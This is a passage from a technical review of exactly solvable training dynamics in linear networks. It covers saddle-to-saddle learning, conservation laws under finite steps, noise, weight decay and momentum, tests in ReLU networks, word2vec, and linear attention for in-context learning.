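Dormant units hardly affect the output, so they do not influence one another. Each one turns to increase its utility, which is the average over the data of its output times the remaining error. In a network with linear units, the size of a unit's weights grows at a relative rate of twice the utility of its direction. The unit becomes active when this rate, added up over time, reaches the logarithm of 1 over its starting size. The active units then minimize the loss together. This changes the remaining error, and therefore the utility of every dormant unit, and the process repeats.

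The algorithm predicts the order and timing of the drops and the loss after each one, but it treats the drops as instantaneous. Kunin and colleagues proved that it agrees with gradient flow in the limit of vanishing initial weights, but their proof covers only diagonal networks with inputs free of accidental linear dependencies, and a general proof is still missing. In simulations of diagonal networks, the loss curves approached the predicted one as the initial weights shrank.

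#### Diagonal networks

The jumps in diagonal networks can be described completely for general data. Pesme and Flammarion (2023) worked out the sequence of jumps for two-layer networks. In *Gradient Flow Dynamics and Implicit Bias of Diagonal Linear Networks*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) extended this result to deeper networks and generic starting directions.

Each coefficient has to cover a distance that depends only on the shape of its starting weights before it becomes noticeable. Its speed is the correlation between its input and the remaining error. The coefficient that takes the least time becomes active first. All active coefficients then minimize the squared error together, but none can change sign, because it would first have to shrink back to its tiny starting size. Inactive coefficients keep the distance they have already covered.

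Zhao and colleagues use a small dataset with two examples and four inputs, (1, 0.5, 0.7, 0) with target 1 and (0.5, 1, 0.1, 0.7) with target 0. If all distances are 1, as in the standard two-layer model, their algorithm gives the following sequence:

| Stage | Time of the jump | Newly active | Coefficients afterwards | Sum of squared errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | – | (0, 0, 0, 0) | 1 |
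| 1 | 1.00 | β_1 | (0.8, 0, 0, 0) | 0.20 |
| 2 | 4.00 | β_3 | (0, 0, 1.4, 0) | 0.02 |
| 3 | 5.63 | β_4 | (0, 0, 1.43, −0.20) | 0 |

The unit of time grows as the logarithm of 1 over the starting size. The network learns to use the first input and later drops it, so the number of coefficients in use does not always rise from one saddle to the next.

Of all perfect fits, the final coefficients have the smallest sum of absolute values. For other starting shapes or depths, Zhao and colleagues proved that training minimizes the sum of absolute values weighted by the distances. Halving the weight of β_1 changes the solution to (1, 0, 0, −0.71), which uses a different pair of inputs. The theorem assumes that a perfect fit exists and that no two coefficients become active at the same moment.

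To check the theory, Zhao and colleagues trained a more complicated model of this type on the same data, starting from weights of size 10⁻⁶⁰ in high-precision arithmetic. The coefficients after each stage closely matched the predictions. Weights that small are useful for testing a limit but impractical for ordinary training, which they list as a limitation.

### Averages in large networks

Large random matrices have predictable eigenvalues. Yarotsky, Golikov and Gusev (2026), in *Gradient Flow Through Diagram Expansions*, use this kind of regularity to calculate the average loss over random starting weights. They write this average as a power series in time, whose coefficients are averages of long products of weights, and keep track of the products with diagrams similar to Feynman diagrams in physics. As the network grows, a few types of diagram outweigh the rest, and in some cases the series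 of those diagrams can be summed in closed form.

Their complete solution is for the symmetric network U U^T, which uses one p-by-H matrix U for both layers and is trained to reproduce the p-by-p identity matrix. The starting weights are Gaussian with variance σ², and the solution holds as p and H go to infinity with H/p and pσ² fixed. It agreed closely with simulations for p = 512 and H = 256, 512 and 1,024. The solution is easy to check because each eigenvalue of U U^T follows a logistic equation, and averaging over the known distribution of starting eigenvalues gives the loss.

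The solution handles random starting weights but not correlated inputs, because the task is equivalent to one with white inputs. Yarotsky and colleagues expect their method to cover finite random datasets, whose covariance is not exactly white, but they do not work out such a case. They also leave open when summing the series is valid.

#### Mean-field equations for random data

*Deep Linear Network Training Dynamics from Random Initialization* (Bordelon and Pehlevan, 2025) treats finite datasets. The number of examples, the input dimension and the width go to infinity in fixed proportions, while the number of training steps stays fixed. The inputs are independent Gaussian variables, but a finite sample of them is not white. With twice as many examples as input dimensions, the sample variance ranges from about 0.09 to 2.9 depending on the direction.

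In this limit, the hidden units in a layer behave like independent copies of the same random process. Two kinds of function describe this process: correlation functions, which measure how similar a layer's values are at two different steps, and response functions, which measure how a small change in the values at one step affects them at a later step. These functions determine one another through a closed set of equations, which a computer solves step by step. The solution gives the typical loss curve for random Gaussian starting weights, a case the exact solutions for white inputs do not cover.

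The equations split the test error into a part that would remain after averaging over many networks and datasets, a part due to limited width and a part due to limited data. They also reproduce the practical observation that under the feature-learning scaling, wider networks train faster and the best learning rate stays about the same, whereas under the NTK scaling the best learning rate shifts as the network gets wider. The calculated loss curves agree with simulations for several widths and depths.

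#### Depth and the speed of learning

Bordelon and Pehlevan extended their theory to inputs whose variances follow a power law. They predicted that feature learning makes the loss fall faster with training time, with the same exponent at every depth. Watanabe, Karakida and Teramae (2026), in *Depth Improves Training-Time Scaling for Difficult Tasks in Deep Linear Networks*, dispute that the exponent is independent of depth. They argue that the prediction relies on extending to deeper networks a relation between the weights and the NTK that holds only for two layers.

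Their model has one output, and gradient flow minimizes the loss on the whole input distribution, not on a sample. The i-th input direction has variance proportional to i^(−a), and the target's coefficient along it is proportional to i^(−b). The difficulty of the task depends on

p = (a + 2b − 1)/a

which is small when much of the target lies along directions of low variance. Starting from sufficiently small random weights, a network with L weight matrices soon has nearly balanced layers, and its preconditioning matrix is approximately

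|β|^(2 − 2/L) (I + (L − 1) n n^T), with n = β/|β|

For L = 2, this is the matrix M of a balanced network with one hidden unit. The first factor acts as a clock that runs faster as |β| grows. Measured on this clock, the loss falls as τ^(−p) at every depth. If p is greater than 1, |β| levels off and the clock runs at a steady rate, so depth does not change the power. If p is less than 1, |β| keeps growing, and in ordinary time the loss falls with the exponent

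pL / (1 + p(L − 1))

For p = 0.4, training a hundred times longer reduces the loss by a factor of about 6 with one weight matrix, 14 with two and 22 with three. For p = 1.4, the factor is about 630 at every depth. Time here starts when the network leaves the origin, so it excludes the first plateau, which is longer in deeper networks.

Watanabe and colleagues proved these powers, but not the constants in front of them, for a period that ends when the network starts to learn the direction with the smallest variance. Simulations with 2,048 inputs gave exponents close to the predictions. For difficult tasks, the same powers hold when the weights start at an ordinary size, but the fitted exponents then approached the predictions only gradually as the number of inputs grew, and more slowly for deeper networks. On a regression task built from the image dataset CIFAR-5M, with p of about 0.48, deeper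 linear networks also reduced the loss faster.

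## Finite steps, noise and weight decay

Most of the formulas so far describe gradient flow. Finite steps, random batches and weight decay all change the imbalance between layers, so practical training ends at different weights from those the exact solutions give.

### The effect of one step

In the scalar model f(x) = u w x, let r = s − uw be the current error. A gradient step of size η gives

u' = u + η r w
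w' = w + η r u

If we square both lines and subtract, the terms 2η r u w cancel, which leaves

u'² − w'² = (1 − η² r²)(u² − w²)

With η = 0.1 and r = 1, one step multiplies the imbalance by 0.99. The imbalance shrinks whenever η|r| is below √2.

Starting from u = 2 and w = 0 with s = 1 and η = 0.1, the errors are 1, 0.6, 0.36, 0.21 and so on, and the imbalance falls from 4 to 3.94. With η = 0.01, it falls only to 3.995. Each step reduces the imbalance by an amount proportional to η², but the number of steps needed grows like 1/η, so the total reduction is roughly proportional to η. The total reduction is larger when training spends a long time on a plateau, where r stays close to s. Starting from u = 0.1 and w = 0 with η = 0.1, the imbalance falls by more than a fifth.

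Medeiros (2026), in *Conservation Law Breaking at the Edge of Stability*, derived a similar rule for deep ReLU networks without bias terms. In each step, the difference between the squared sizes of adjacent layers changes by η² times the difference between the squared sizes of their gradients. In experiments with a fixed number of steps, the total drift grew roughly as η^1.16 for a ReLU network and η^1.10 for a two-layer linear one. The exponent should be near 1 if most of the error has vanished by the end, and 2 if the error has barely changed.

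In a wider network with inputs on a line, each step multiplies p = (u + w)/2 by 1 + ηr and q = (u − w)/2 by 1 − ηr. The ratios between the entries of p for different hidden units therefore stay constant, as do those for q, and gradient descent conserves all but one of the 2h − 1 independent constants of gradient flow. The area of the parallelogram that u and w span shrinks by the same factor as the imbalance, so for a positive target the layers end up more nearly parallel than under gradient flow.

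With several inputs, finite steps can also create an imbalance. For one hidden unit and white inputs, let e = β* − a w be the remaining error and δ = a² − |w|² the imbalance. Hofmann (2026), in *The Map Behind the Flow*, derived a formula that in this notation reads

δ' = (1 − η²|e|²) δ − η² A²

where A is the area of the parallelogram that w and e span. The last term appears because a push at right angles to w always makes w longer. A balanced start therefore drifts towards larger incoming weights until w points along the target.

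### Flatter minima

At a perfect fit, the curvature of the loss is K = u² + w² = sqrt(c² + 4s²), so a smaller imbalance c means a flatter minimum. Beneventano and Woodworth explain the drift geometrically. Gradient flow follows a hyperbola, which bends away from the origin, but a finite step follows the tangent and lands on a hyperbola closer to the line u = w. In the run from u = 2 with η = 0.1, K ends at 4.42, compared with 4.47 under gradient flow.

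They also found a trade-off between speed and flatness. The final imbalance is approximately the initial imbalance times exp(−η² × the sum of all squared errors), so slow training shrinks it more. A smaller imbalance makes K smaller, which slows training. All perfect fits compute the same function in this model, so it cannot show whether flatter minima generalize better.

### The catapult

Close to a perfect fit, a step multiplies the error by about 1 − ηK. The run can settle there only if K is below 2/η. If the minimum that gradient flow would reach is sharper than this, gradient descent has to end somewhere else. Take s = 1, u = 2.2 and w = 0. Gradient flow ends at K = 5.24, but with η = 0.5 the limit is 4:

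| Step | u | w | Output uw | Loss | Imbalance | K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.200 | 0 | 0 | 0.500 | 4.84 | 4.84 |
| 1 | 2.200 | 1.100 | 2.420 | 1.008 | 3.63 | 6.05 |
| 2 | 1.419 | −0.462 | −0.656 | 1.370 | 1.80 | 2.23 |
| 3 | 1.037 | 0.713 | 0.739 | 0.034 | 0.57 | 1.58 |
| 4 | 1.130 | 0.848 | 0.958 | 0.001 | 0.56 | 2.00 |
| 5 | 1.147 | 0.872 | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.56 | 2.08 |

The loss nearly triples, and then the run converges to a minimum less than half as sharp as the one gradient flow would have found. This is the catapult, an effect that Hofmann credits to a 2020 paper by Lewkowycz and colleagues. The exact change in K over one step shows how it works:

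K' − K = η r² (ηK − 4) + 4η r s

When the error is large compared with the target, the first term dominates, and K falls if ηK is below 4. The growing error thus reduces the sharpness that made it grow. Beneventano and Woodworth cite an earlier proof that gradient descent converges in this model for step sizes up to about 4 divided by the sharpness, twice the classical limit.

For starts just beyond the limit, Hofmann calculated where the run ends. With s = 1, ε = ηK − 2 and μ = 2(1 − η²)/η², the quantity

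(μ + 4ε) / (μ + 2ε)²

has the same value before and after the burst of oscillation. The formula is an approximation for η slightly below 1. With η = 0.9, a run that starts near a perfect fit with K = 2.33 should end at about K = 2.16, which is below the limit of 2.22 and not exactly at it.

In larger networks, the sharpness often rises to 2/η during training and then hovers there, a regime called the edge of stability. *Symmetry Breaking at the Edge of Stability via Central Flow Analysis* (Elosegui Borras and Arvanitidis, 2026) uses equations that average over gradient descent's oscillations. In the scalar model, the oscillations pull the imbalance towards zero until they stop, and the imbalance then stays fixed, generally at a nonzero value. In wider linear networks, an oscillation along a single direction can change only one combination of the conserved quantities at any moment.

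### Exact results for discrete steps

If the scalar model starts with u = w = x and the target is 1, gradient descent repeats the map

x' = x + η x (1 − x²)

Hofmann worked out its behavior for every step size up to 2. For η below 1, the weights converge to a perfect fit. Between 1 and 1.236, they alternate forever between two values, and at larger η the cycle doubles in length again and again until the motion becomes chaotic, beginning at about η = 1.302. At η = 2 there is an exact formula for every step. If x starts at √2 cos θ, then after n steps it equals

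(−1)^n √2 cos(3^n θ)

Any error in the starting angle triples at each step, so even an exact formula gives no useful long-range prediction here.

For several patterns with aligned, balanced weights, each pattern has its own step-size limit, η = 1/s_i. With targets of 3 and 1 and η = 0.4, the strength of the first pattern ends up alternating between 1.60 and 3.90, while that of the second converges to 1. If η times the sum of the two targets exceeds 2, the alignment is unstable and small misalignments between the patterns grow.

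*Balancing Learning Rates Across Layers* (Pang, Kothapalli and colleagues, 2026) calculates the test loss of two-layer linear networks after one and two steps, when the layers have separate learning rates η_1 and η_2. The weights start as random orthogonal matrices, and the numbers of inputs, hidden units, outputs and examples all equal h. If the sum of the two rates is fixed, the loss after one step increases with the product η_1 η_2, so equal rates are the worst choice. After two steps, equal rates become a local optimum in wide networks, because each layer's first update improves the other layer's second gradient.

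The one-step result is weaker than the two-step result. With h = 1,000 and a total rate of 2h^1.5, the formula for one step gives a loss of 0.880 for equal rates and 0.879 if one layer gets the whole rate. After two steps, the losses are 0.590 and 0.764. Despite the word "exact" in the paper's subtitle, the formulas leave out the smaller parts of the gradients. The bound on the resulting error after one step is of order 1/h, as large as the 0.001 gap between the one-step losses, although the formulas closely matched simulations at this width.

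### Weight decay

Weight decay of strength g adds the penalty (g/2)(u² + w²) to the loss. Gradient flow becomes

du/dt = r w − g u
dw/dt = r u − g w

The terms with r cancel in the derivative of u² − w² as before, and the decay terms leave dc/dt = −2g c. The imbalance therefore shrinks as

c(t) = c(0) e^(−2gt)

whatever the data. Marcotte and colleagues proved a general version in 2025. Every quantity conserved under weight decay is an ordinary conservation law evaluated at the weights multiplied by e^(gt), so decay neither adds laws nor removes any. For laws that are quadratic in the weights, this gives the factor e^(−2gt).

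Each gradient step multiplies the scalar model's imbalance by (1 − ηg)² − η²r², where η is the step size, g is the weight decay coefficient and r is the error. For η = 0.1 and g = 0.0001, decay alone halves the imbalance in about 35,000 steps. The finite-step term, η²r², is larger than the decay term while the error is above 0.045, so finite steps cause most of the reduction in imbalance early in training and decay causes most of it later.

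### Momentum and Adam

Momentum adds a fraction of the previous step to each new one. In the limit of small steps, the weights then move like particles with friction ω:

d²u/dt² = −ω du/dt + r w
d²w/dt² = −ω dw/dt + r u

The imbalance now obeys

d²c/dt² + ω dc/dt = 2 (du/dt)² − 2 (dw/dt)²

so it changes even when the steps are infinitely small. The smaller weight usually moves faster, which reduces the imbalance.

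Marcotte and colleagues report that momentum generally leaves fewer conservation laws and that these depend on time and velocity as well as on the weights. A linear network with two hidden units shows why. The equations with momentum come from a Lagrangian, so Noether's theorem applies. Rescaling a unit changes the speed of its weights and no longer gives a law, but rotating the two units into each other preserves the speeds. The rotation, which gives no law under gradient flow, now keeps

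e^(ωt) (u_1 · du_2/dt − u_2 · du_1/dt + v_1 · dv_2/dt − v_2 · dv_1/dt)

constant.

Adam, a widely used training method, also rescales the step for each weight separately. Marcotte and colleagues studied a simplified version in which all weights move at the same speed and only the signs of the gradients matter. They found numerically that two-layer linear networks have no conservation laws under this method, except in the scalar model, where |u| − |w| is constant. Starting from u = 2 and w = 0 with s = 1, the method ends at u = 2.41 and w = 0.41, where K is 6, compared with 4.47 for gradient flow. The choice of optimizer can therefore also lead to sharper minima.

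### Minibatch noise

If each step uses a random batch of examples, the error r in the scalar model becomes a random number ρ that depends on the batch. The formula for one step still holds with ρ in place of r, so each step multiplies the imbalance by 1 − η²ρ². When training uses the full dataset, the imbalance levels off as r goes to zero. But ρ keeps fluctuating between batches unless the network fits every example exactly, so the imbalance keeps shrinking towards zero, whatever its starting value.

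*Noise Balance and Stationary Distribution of Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2023) derives this effect for any pair of layers with the rescaling symmetry. On average, |u|² − |w|² changes at the rate

T × (total variance of the gradient for u − total variance of the gradient for w)

where T measures the strength of the noise. In the scalar model, the gradient for u is proportional to w and the gradient for w is proportional to u. The smaller weight therefore receives the noisier updates, and random jitter increases its average square.

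Hofmann calculated the rate for a related case in which the target fluctuates randomly at each step with standard deviation σ. For s = 1 and small σ, the imbalance near a balanced fit shrinks by a fraction of about η²σ²/(1 − η) per step. With η = σ = 0.1, it halves about every 6,200 steps.

For wider networks with inputs on a line, Xu and Ziyin note that stochastic training ends with aligned layers almost regardless of the starting weights, whereas the alignment in their exact solution depends strongly on them. They add that the difference is large even if the noise is very small, but weak noise takes a long time to align the layers. In the earlier example with 200 hidden units and starting weights of typical size 1, gradient flow leaves the layers 89.7 degrees apart. With η = 0.001 and σ = 0.1, noise would take about 500 million steps to raise the alignment from 0.005 to 0.7, so the exact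 solution would still give nearly the right weights in a run of ordinary length.

### Drift in large networks

Marcotte and colleagues proved that, if the gradients stay bounded on average, the expected change in a quadratic conservation law under stochastic gradient descent is at most a constant times the sum of the squared step sizes. This bound grows in proportion to the number of steps if the step size is fixed, but stays finite if the step size falls like one over the step number. They trained ResNet-18, an image classifier, on CIFAR-10 with learning rates between 0.001 and 0.005 and without momentum or weight decay. The drift in the first residual block grew in proportion to the square of the learning rate, as the bound suggests, but these runs lasted only 50 steps.

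In *Neural Mechanics*, Kunin, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2020) replaced gradient flow with a differential equation that includes corrections for finite steps, weight decay, momentum and random batches. They solved it for the quantities that gradient flow would conserve. One of these is the length of a unit's incoming weight vector in a network with batch normalization, which rescales each hidden value using its mean and variance over the batch. Because of this rescaling, multiplying the weight vector by a positive number doesn't change the output, so the gradient is perpendicular to the vector and gradient flow keeps its length constant. A finite step in that perpendicular direction always makes the vector longer, while weight decay makes it shorter.

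They tested the solutions on VGG-16, another image classifier, using the Tiny ImageNet dataset. In a run with a learning rate of 0.1 and weight decay of 0.0001, the individual weights moved erratically, but the squared length of each channel's weights followed a smooth curve. The formulas described the combined quantities well, both with and without batch normalization, even though no formula is known for the individual weights of such a network.

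## Do the predictions hold in nonlinear networks?

The exact solutions do not cover the nonlinear activation functions that practical networks use. They still suggest how nonlinear networks should behave, for example when their layers should align or how far their weights should move. An experiment supports a theory most strongly when its result matches a number the theory predicted in advance and competing explanations predict a different one. Most published tests check only whether a quantity rises or falls, and most use small networks.

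### Alignment between layers

In a linear network with inputs on a line, the layer alignment ζ rises if the network starts below its target and falls if it starts above. Xu and Ziyin looked for the same behavior in two-layer networks with one input, 10,000 hidden units, and ReLU, leaky ReLU, sigmoid or swish (also called SiLU) activations.

For the linear network, the exact solution predicts that ζ ends at 0.89 if the output multiplier γ is 1/h and at 0.02 if it is 1/√h, given random starting weights of typical size 1 and a target of 2. For the other activations, the paper reports only qualitative agreement. ζ rose under the feature-learning scaling, hardly changed under the kernel scaling, and fell when the layers started nearly parallel and the initial output was too large. Using ten input components or a learning rate 15 times larger did not change these directions.

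The ReLU result is a weaker test than it seems. With one input and no bias terms, each unit responds only to inputs with the same sign as its incoming weight. As long as no incoming weight changes sign, the network consists of two separate linear networks, and the exact solution applies to each.

A four-layer ReLU network on MNIST is further from the solvable case. For weight matrices U and W of adjacent layers, Xu and Ziyin define alignment as |UW|/(|U||W|). They trained on 2,000 images at once, because the noise from random batches would align the layers by itself. Alignment rose during training when the network started with standard weights, but not when it started with much larger ones. The theory gives no value for this ratio, so the experiment tests only whether alignment rises. The general idea of lazy training predicts the same result, since weights that barely move relative to their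 starting size cannot align.

In the ResNet-18 test, multiplying the starting weights by a larger factor lowered test accuracy on CIFAR-10 and left the network with larger final weights, although every version fit the training data perfectly. Xu and Ziyin argue that only disalignment can explain this, but the test does not measure alignment. ResNet-18 uses batch normalization, so multiplying the weights of a normalized layer by σ only makes each step σ² times smaller relative to the weights. Slower learning and a larger starting size could therefore produce both results without any change in alignment.

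### Switching between the two phases

Xu and Ziyin tested whether the learning rate and output multiplier also switch nonlinear networks between the phases. They trained two-layer ReLU networks on CIFAR-10 with cross-entropy loss for 10,000 passes through the data. They chose the settings so that the kernel and feature-learning versions of each scheme were identical only at width 100.

Moving the Kaiming network into the feature-learning phase raised test accuracy by about 5 percentage points, while moving the Xavier network into the kernel phase lowered it by about 10 points. The criterion predicts which version should keep a fixed kernel but not its accuracy on images, so the experiment measured these gaps without testing a prediction of their size. In a related experiment at a fixed width of 2,000, only networks in the feature-learning phase reached 100% training accuracy, and their test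 accuracy was again about 5 points higher.

The movement of the weights provides a numerical test. In the kernel phase, the distance the first layer moves, relative to its starting size, should shrink as the width h grows, in proportion to h^(−e). The exponents e were:

| Scheme, kernel phase | Published prediction | Measured in ReLU networks | Exact linear solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| NTK | 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.5 |
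| Xavier | 1 | 1.08 | 1 |
| Kaiming | 2 | 1.93 | 1.5 |

The last column follows from the weight formulas. Deep in the kernel phase, training changes the incoming weights w by about u₀/(2ρ), where u₀ is the initial outgoing weights and ρ is the ratio that defines the phase. Under the Kaiming scheme, ρ grows like h and the outgoing weights start smaller than the incoming ones by a factor of √h, so the relative change in w shrinks like h^(−1.5), which gives the exponent of 1.5. With 10,000 hidden units and a target of 1, the first layer changes by one part in a million. The published derivation neglects the outgoing weights here, so it drops the leading term and keeps a smaller one.

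The measured 1.93 therefore agrees with the published prediction but not with the solvable model. Unless the experiment differed from its description, this result is evidence against applying the model's scaling to ReLU networks. The other two exponents match the model, but they also follow from a simple estimate of how far weights must move to fit a target in the lazy regime.

### Why a ReLU unit behaves differently

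In the linear network with one hidden unit, a large positive imbalance δ = a² − |w|² lets the incoming weights turn quickly while the NTK hardly changes. Kunin and colleagues showed that if the unit has a ReLU activation, turning the weights also changes the NTK, because their direction determines which inputs activate the unit.

Take a two-layer network that sums a_k max(w_k · x, 0) over its hidden units. Let g_k be the average over the training data of the remaining error times x, with inputs that do not activate unit k counted as zero. Then

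da_k/dt = w_k · g_k
dw_k/dt = a_k g_k

The imbalance of each unit is conserved, and the product a_k w_k follows the linear equation with its own g_k in place of a shared g. The NTK becomes

K(x, x') = sum over units active on both x and x' of x^T M_k x', with M_k = a_k² I + w_k w_k^T

K can therefore change because the matrices M_k change, as in a linear network, or because units switch on or off for particular inputs.

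A single ReLU unit shows the difference when the target is linear and the inputs are white and spread evenly over all directions in a plane. The active inputs contribute exactly half of the average over all inputs, so the unit follows the linear solution at half the speed. From the earlier start with δ = 10, the incoming weights turn by 53 degrees and M_k stays within a few percent of 10 I. This turn switches the unit on or off for 30% of the inputs. The kernel distance S ends at 0.44, compared with 0.00001 for the linear unit.

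With a large negative δ, a unit hardly turns, and a wide network fits the data by adjusting outgoing weights while its activation patterns stay almost fixed. If the network has too few units to fit the data this way, the units turn later in training. With a balanced start, units turn and grow at comparable speeds. As in the linear network, a unit turns fastest when its outgoing weight is large and its incoming weights are short, and it can do so without its weights moving far. Unlike linear networks, which learn features fastest from balanced starts, ReLU networks can learn features faster when the first layer learns faster than the second.

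Kunin and colleagues first tested this on the kind of network their analysis covers. They trained a ReLU network with 50 hidden units to imitate one with three, using 1,000 examples with 100 input components each. They varied the imbalance and the overall size of the starting weights, averaging 16 runs per setting. Test loss was lowest with small starting weights and large positive imbalance. The figure's caption calls this region "lazy", but the paper's text implies "rich". The units' activation patterns changed a great deal in this region while the weights moved only a short distance, as the analysis predicts. The linear theory puts large positive imbalance in the kernel regime, so the experiment distinguishes the two theories. The results support the ReLU analysis, but the task was small and artificial.

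*Make Haste Slowly* (2025) approaches ReLU networks by a different route and calculates the dynamics of linear modules from which it builds the network.

### Four tests of a faster first layer

Kunin and colleagues also tested deeper networks, to which the theory does not strictly apply. They divided the first layer's starting weights by a number α, so this layer learns faster relative to the rest when α is above 1. In networks without normalization layers, they also multiplied the last layer's starting weights by α, which leaves the network's starting function unchanged.

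They trained LeNet-5, a small convolutional network, on MNIST and recorded which hidden units were active. Early in training, the NTK changed substantially even with standard starting weights, and this change correlated more with changes in activation patterns than with large weight movements. The NTK changed more when the first layer learned faster and less when it learned slower, as the theory predicted. Measuring activation patterns alongside the NTK also tests the theory's mechanism, but the correlation does not show how much of the NTK's change comes from units switching on or off.

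The second test trained a small ResNet, with filters enlarged to 15 by 15 pixels, to classify CIFAR-10 images. Making the first layer learn faster gave smoother filters that looked more like edge detectors, with similar accuracy. The caption in the appendix attributes the smoother filters to α below 1 and calls this a "small initialization", although dividing the weights by such an α makes them larger. A simpler explanation is that a trained filter is the sum of its random starting values and what it has learned, and this experiment used no weight decay to remove the random part. Shrinking the starting values alone would make the filters smoother.

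Another test used the random hierarchy model, an artificial task in which rules expand a class label into features, each feature into smaller features, and so on. With the chosen settings, the rules generate 131,072 different inputs. A network with three hidden layers of 64 units needed fewer training examples when its first layer learned faster. The experiment covered six values of α from 0.03 to 10, with six runs for each. The theory predicts the direction of this effect but not its size at a given α. The network is also small, with about 13,000 weights.

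The last test concerned grokking, or delayed generalization. Kunin and colleagues trained a single-layer transformer on modular arithmetic and divided its embedding weights, less than 6% of all parameters, by α. They separately varied the output scale, which earlier work had linked to grokking by describing it as a late change from lazy to rich training. The network reached 99% validation accuracy soonest with small embeddings and an output scale that favours feature learning. An explanation based on output scale alone would not predict the effect of the embeddings. Nam and colleagues argue more generally that layers still influence each other in nonlinear networks, so their relative sizes can affect when grokking happens. Neither paper gives a formula for the delay in a transformer.

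### Word embeddings

Solvable models can also approximate algorithms used in practice. Word2vec, published in 2013, assigns each word a vector, called its embedding, and adjusts the vectors so that words that often occur near each other have a large dot product. The resulting vectors can complete analogies. For example, the vector for "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lies close to the vector for "queen". Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025) solved a close approximation of word2vec in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*.

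They replaced the loss by its expansion for small dot products, which is quadratic in each dot product, and used the same vectors for a word and for its neighbours. They also weighted the word pairs so that frequent ones do not dominate. If W holds one word vector in each row, the loss then becomes, up to a constant factor and an added constant,

|W W^T − M*|²

The target matrix M* depends only on how often words occur together. If P_ij is the share of nearby pairs that consist of words i and j, and P_i is the frequency of word i, then

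M*_ij = (P_ij − P_i P_j) / (½ (P_ij + P_i P_j))

An entry is 0 if two words occur together as often as they would by chance, 1 if they do so three times as often, and −2 if they never do.

When training starts from very small weights, the model learns the eigenvectors of M* one at a time, largest eigenvalue first, and each grows along the logistic curve of the scalar model. The initial weights need not be aligned, although the argument is not yet a full proof. The equations are solvable because of how the word pairs are weighted. Karkada and colleagues speculate that word2vec's usual tricks for frequent words do for text what whitening does for images. With general weights on the word pairs, the problem becomes a weighted matrix factorization, for which they cannot describe the training path.

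They trained word2vec and the solvable model on 2 billion words of English Wikipedia, with 10,000 different words and 200 numbers per word. The predicted growth of the patterns agreed well with the solvable model's training curves, even though the runs used random batches, finite steps and starting weights that were not small. The patterns of word2vec itself mixed slightly over time but grew in a similar way. The final embeddings scored as follows on standard benchmarks:

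| Method | Google analogies | MEN similarity | WordSim353 similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| word2vec, trained | 68.0% | 0.744 | 0.698 |
| Solvable model, trained | 65.1% | 0.755 | 0.682 |
| Solvable model, computed from M* | 66.3% | 0.755 | 0.683 |
| Positive PMI, factorized | 50.6% | 0.740 | 0.690 |
| PMI, factorized | 8.4% | 0.448 | 0.221 |

Pointwise mutual information (PMI) is the logarithm of how many times more often two words occur together than they would by chance. Word2vec would learn the matrix of PMI values if its vectors had enough dimensions, so earlier theory suggested factorizing that matrix directly. Positive PMI sets the matrix's negative entries to zero.

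This is the best test of a solvable model described here. The computed embeddings depend only on word counts and the weighting of pairs, and they are not fitted to the analogy benchmark. They still come within 2 points of word2vec, while the older account fails badly. The similarity benchmarks distinguish the theories less clearly, because positive PMI does about as well as M* on both. Karkada and colleagues also compared the vectors themselves. The three strongest patterns in both trained models correspond to biography, government and geography, and the later patterns match apart from small changes in order.

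The word2vec model has 2 million weights, which makes it larger than most networks in this field but far smaller than current embedding models. It is also only a partial test of what a nonlinear network adds, because it is a two-layer linear network whose only nonlinearity is in the loss.

*Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) applies the formulas of Saxe and colleagues to a simplified model of predicting the next word. With squared error, the model learns the patterns one after another, but a suitable weighting makes it learn them all at the same time. The closed formulas do not cover cross-entropy, the loss normally used to train language models.

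### Linear attention

In-context learning is a language model's ability to solve a new task from examples in its prompt, without any change in its weights. *Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning in Linear Attention* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2025) studies how an attention layer acquires this ability when the softmax function is removed.

Each training sequence contains N pairs (x_n, y_n) with y_n = c · x_n, followed by a new input x_q for which the layer must predict the output. The vector c changes from sequence to sequence, so the layer has to infer it from the pairs. Let r be the average of y_n x_n over the pairs. If each attention head i merges its query and key weights into one matrix A_i and has a value weight v_i, the prediction is

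sum over heads of v_i r^T A_i x_q

This is a two-layer linear network whose inputs are all the products of an entry of r and an entry of x_q, and whose hidden units are the heads. If the x_n are white and have D components, these products are also white, up to a common factor, and training from very small weights gives a logistic curve with growth rate 2√D. The network has only one output, so it learns a single pattern and its loss has one plateau followed by one drop.

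Practical attention layers keep queries and keys separate, so each head multiplies three sets of weights. If each head has one query vector and one key vector, it can learn only one direction of the inputs at a time. Zhang and colleagues found that training from small weights learns the directions in order of variance, with a plateau before each. A direction with variance λ is learned in a time proportional to 1/λ². The size v(t) of the growing head obeys

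dv/dt = λ² v² − λ³ (1 + (1 + T/λ)/N) v⁵

where T is the sum of all the variances. This equation has no general closed solution for v as a function of time, but a computer solves it easily.

The heights of the plateaus do have a formula. For four directions with variances 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 and 31 example pairs, the loss should start at 1, pause at 0.64, 0.38 and 0.21, and end at 0.14. Simulations of linear attention from six random starts matched these values. They confirm the approximations behind the calculation, but they don't show whether the result holds for attention with a softmax.

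Zhang and colleagues therefore repeated the runs with softmax attention and otherwise the same settings. The loss again dropped once with merged weights and several times with separate ones. This supports the idea that the number of stages depends on how the layer factors its weights, since a general tendency of small networks to learn in stages would not by itself explain the difference. However, they claim only that the pattern is similar, not that the heights or times match, and the layers had at most eight heads and inputs of four components.

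### Softmax attention and transformers

We have a mathematical reason to expect some of this to carry over. *Softmax as Linear Attention in the Large-Prompt Regime* (2025) proves for the same regression task that training softmax attention approaches training linear attention as the prompt gets longer. The exact formulas no longer hold for prompts of finite length. *In-Context Linear Regression Demystified* (2025) reduces the training of softmax attention with several heads to a few equations for an approximate loss, but these have no closed-form solution.

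Other work extends the solvable models. *Theory of Scaling Laws for In-Context Regression* (2025) fixes the size of two sets of weights in a linear attention module and finds that, with a balanced initialization, a single number describes the remaining weights. The predicted power law for the loss closely matches the simulated curves. Bai and Huang (2026), in *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning*, solve a single linear attention head exactly for a finite number of training examples, so they can track memorization as well as generalization.

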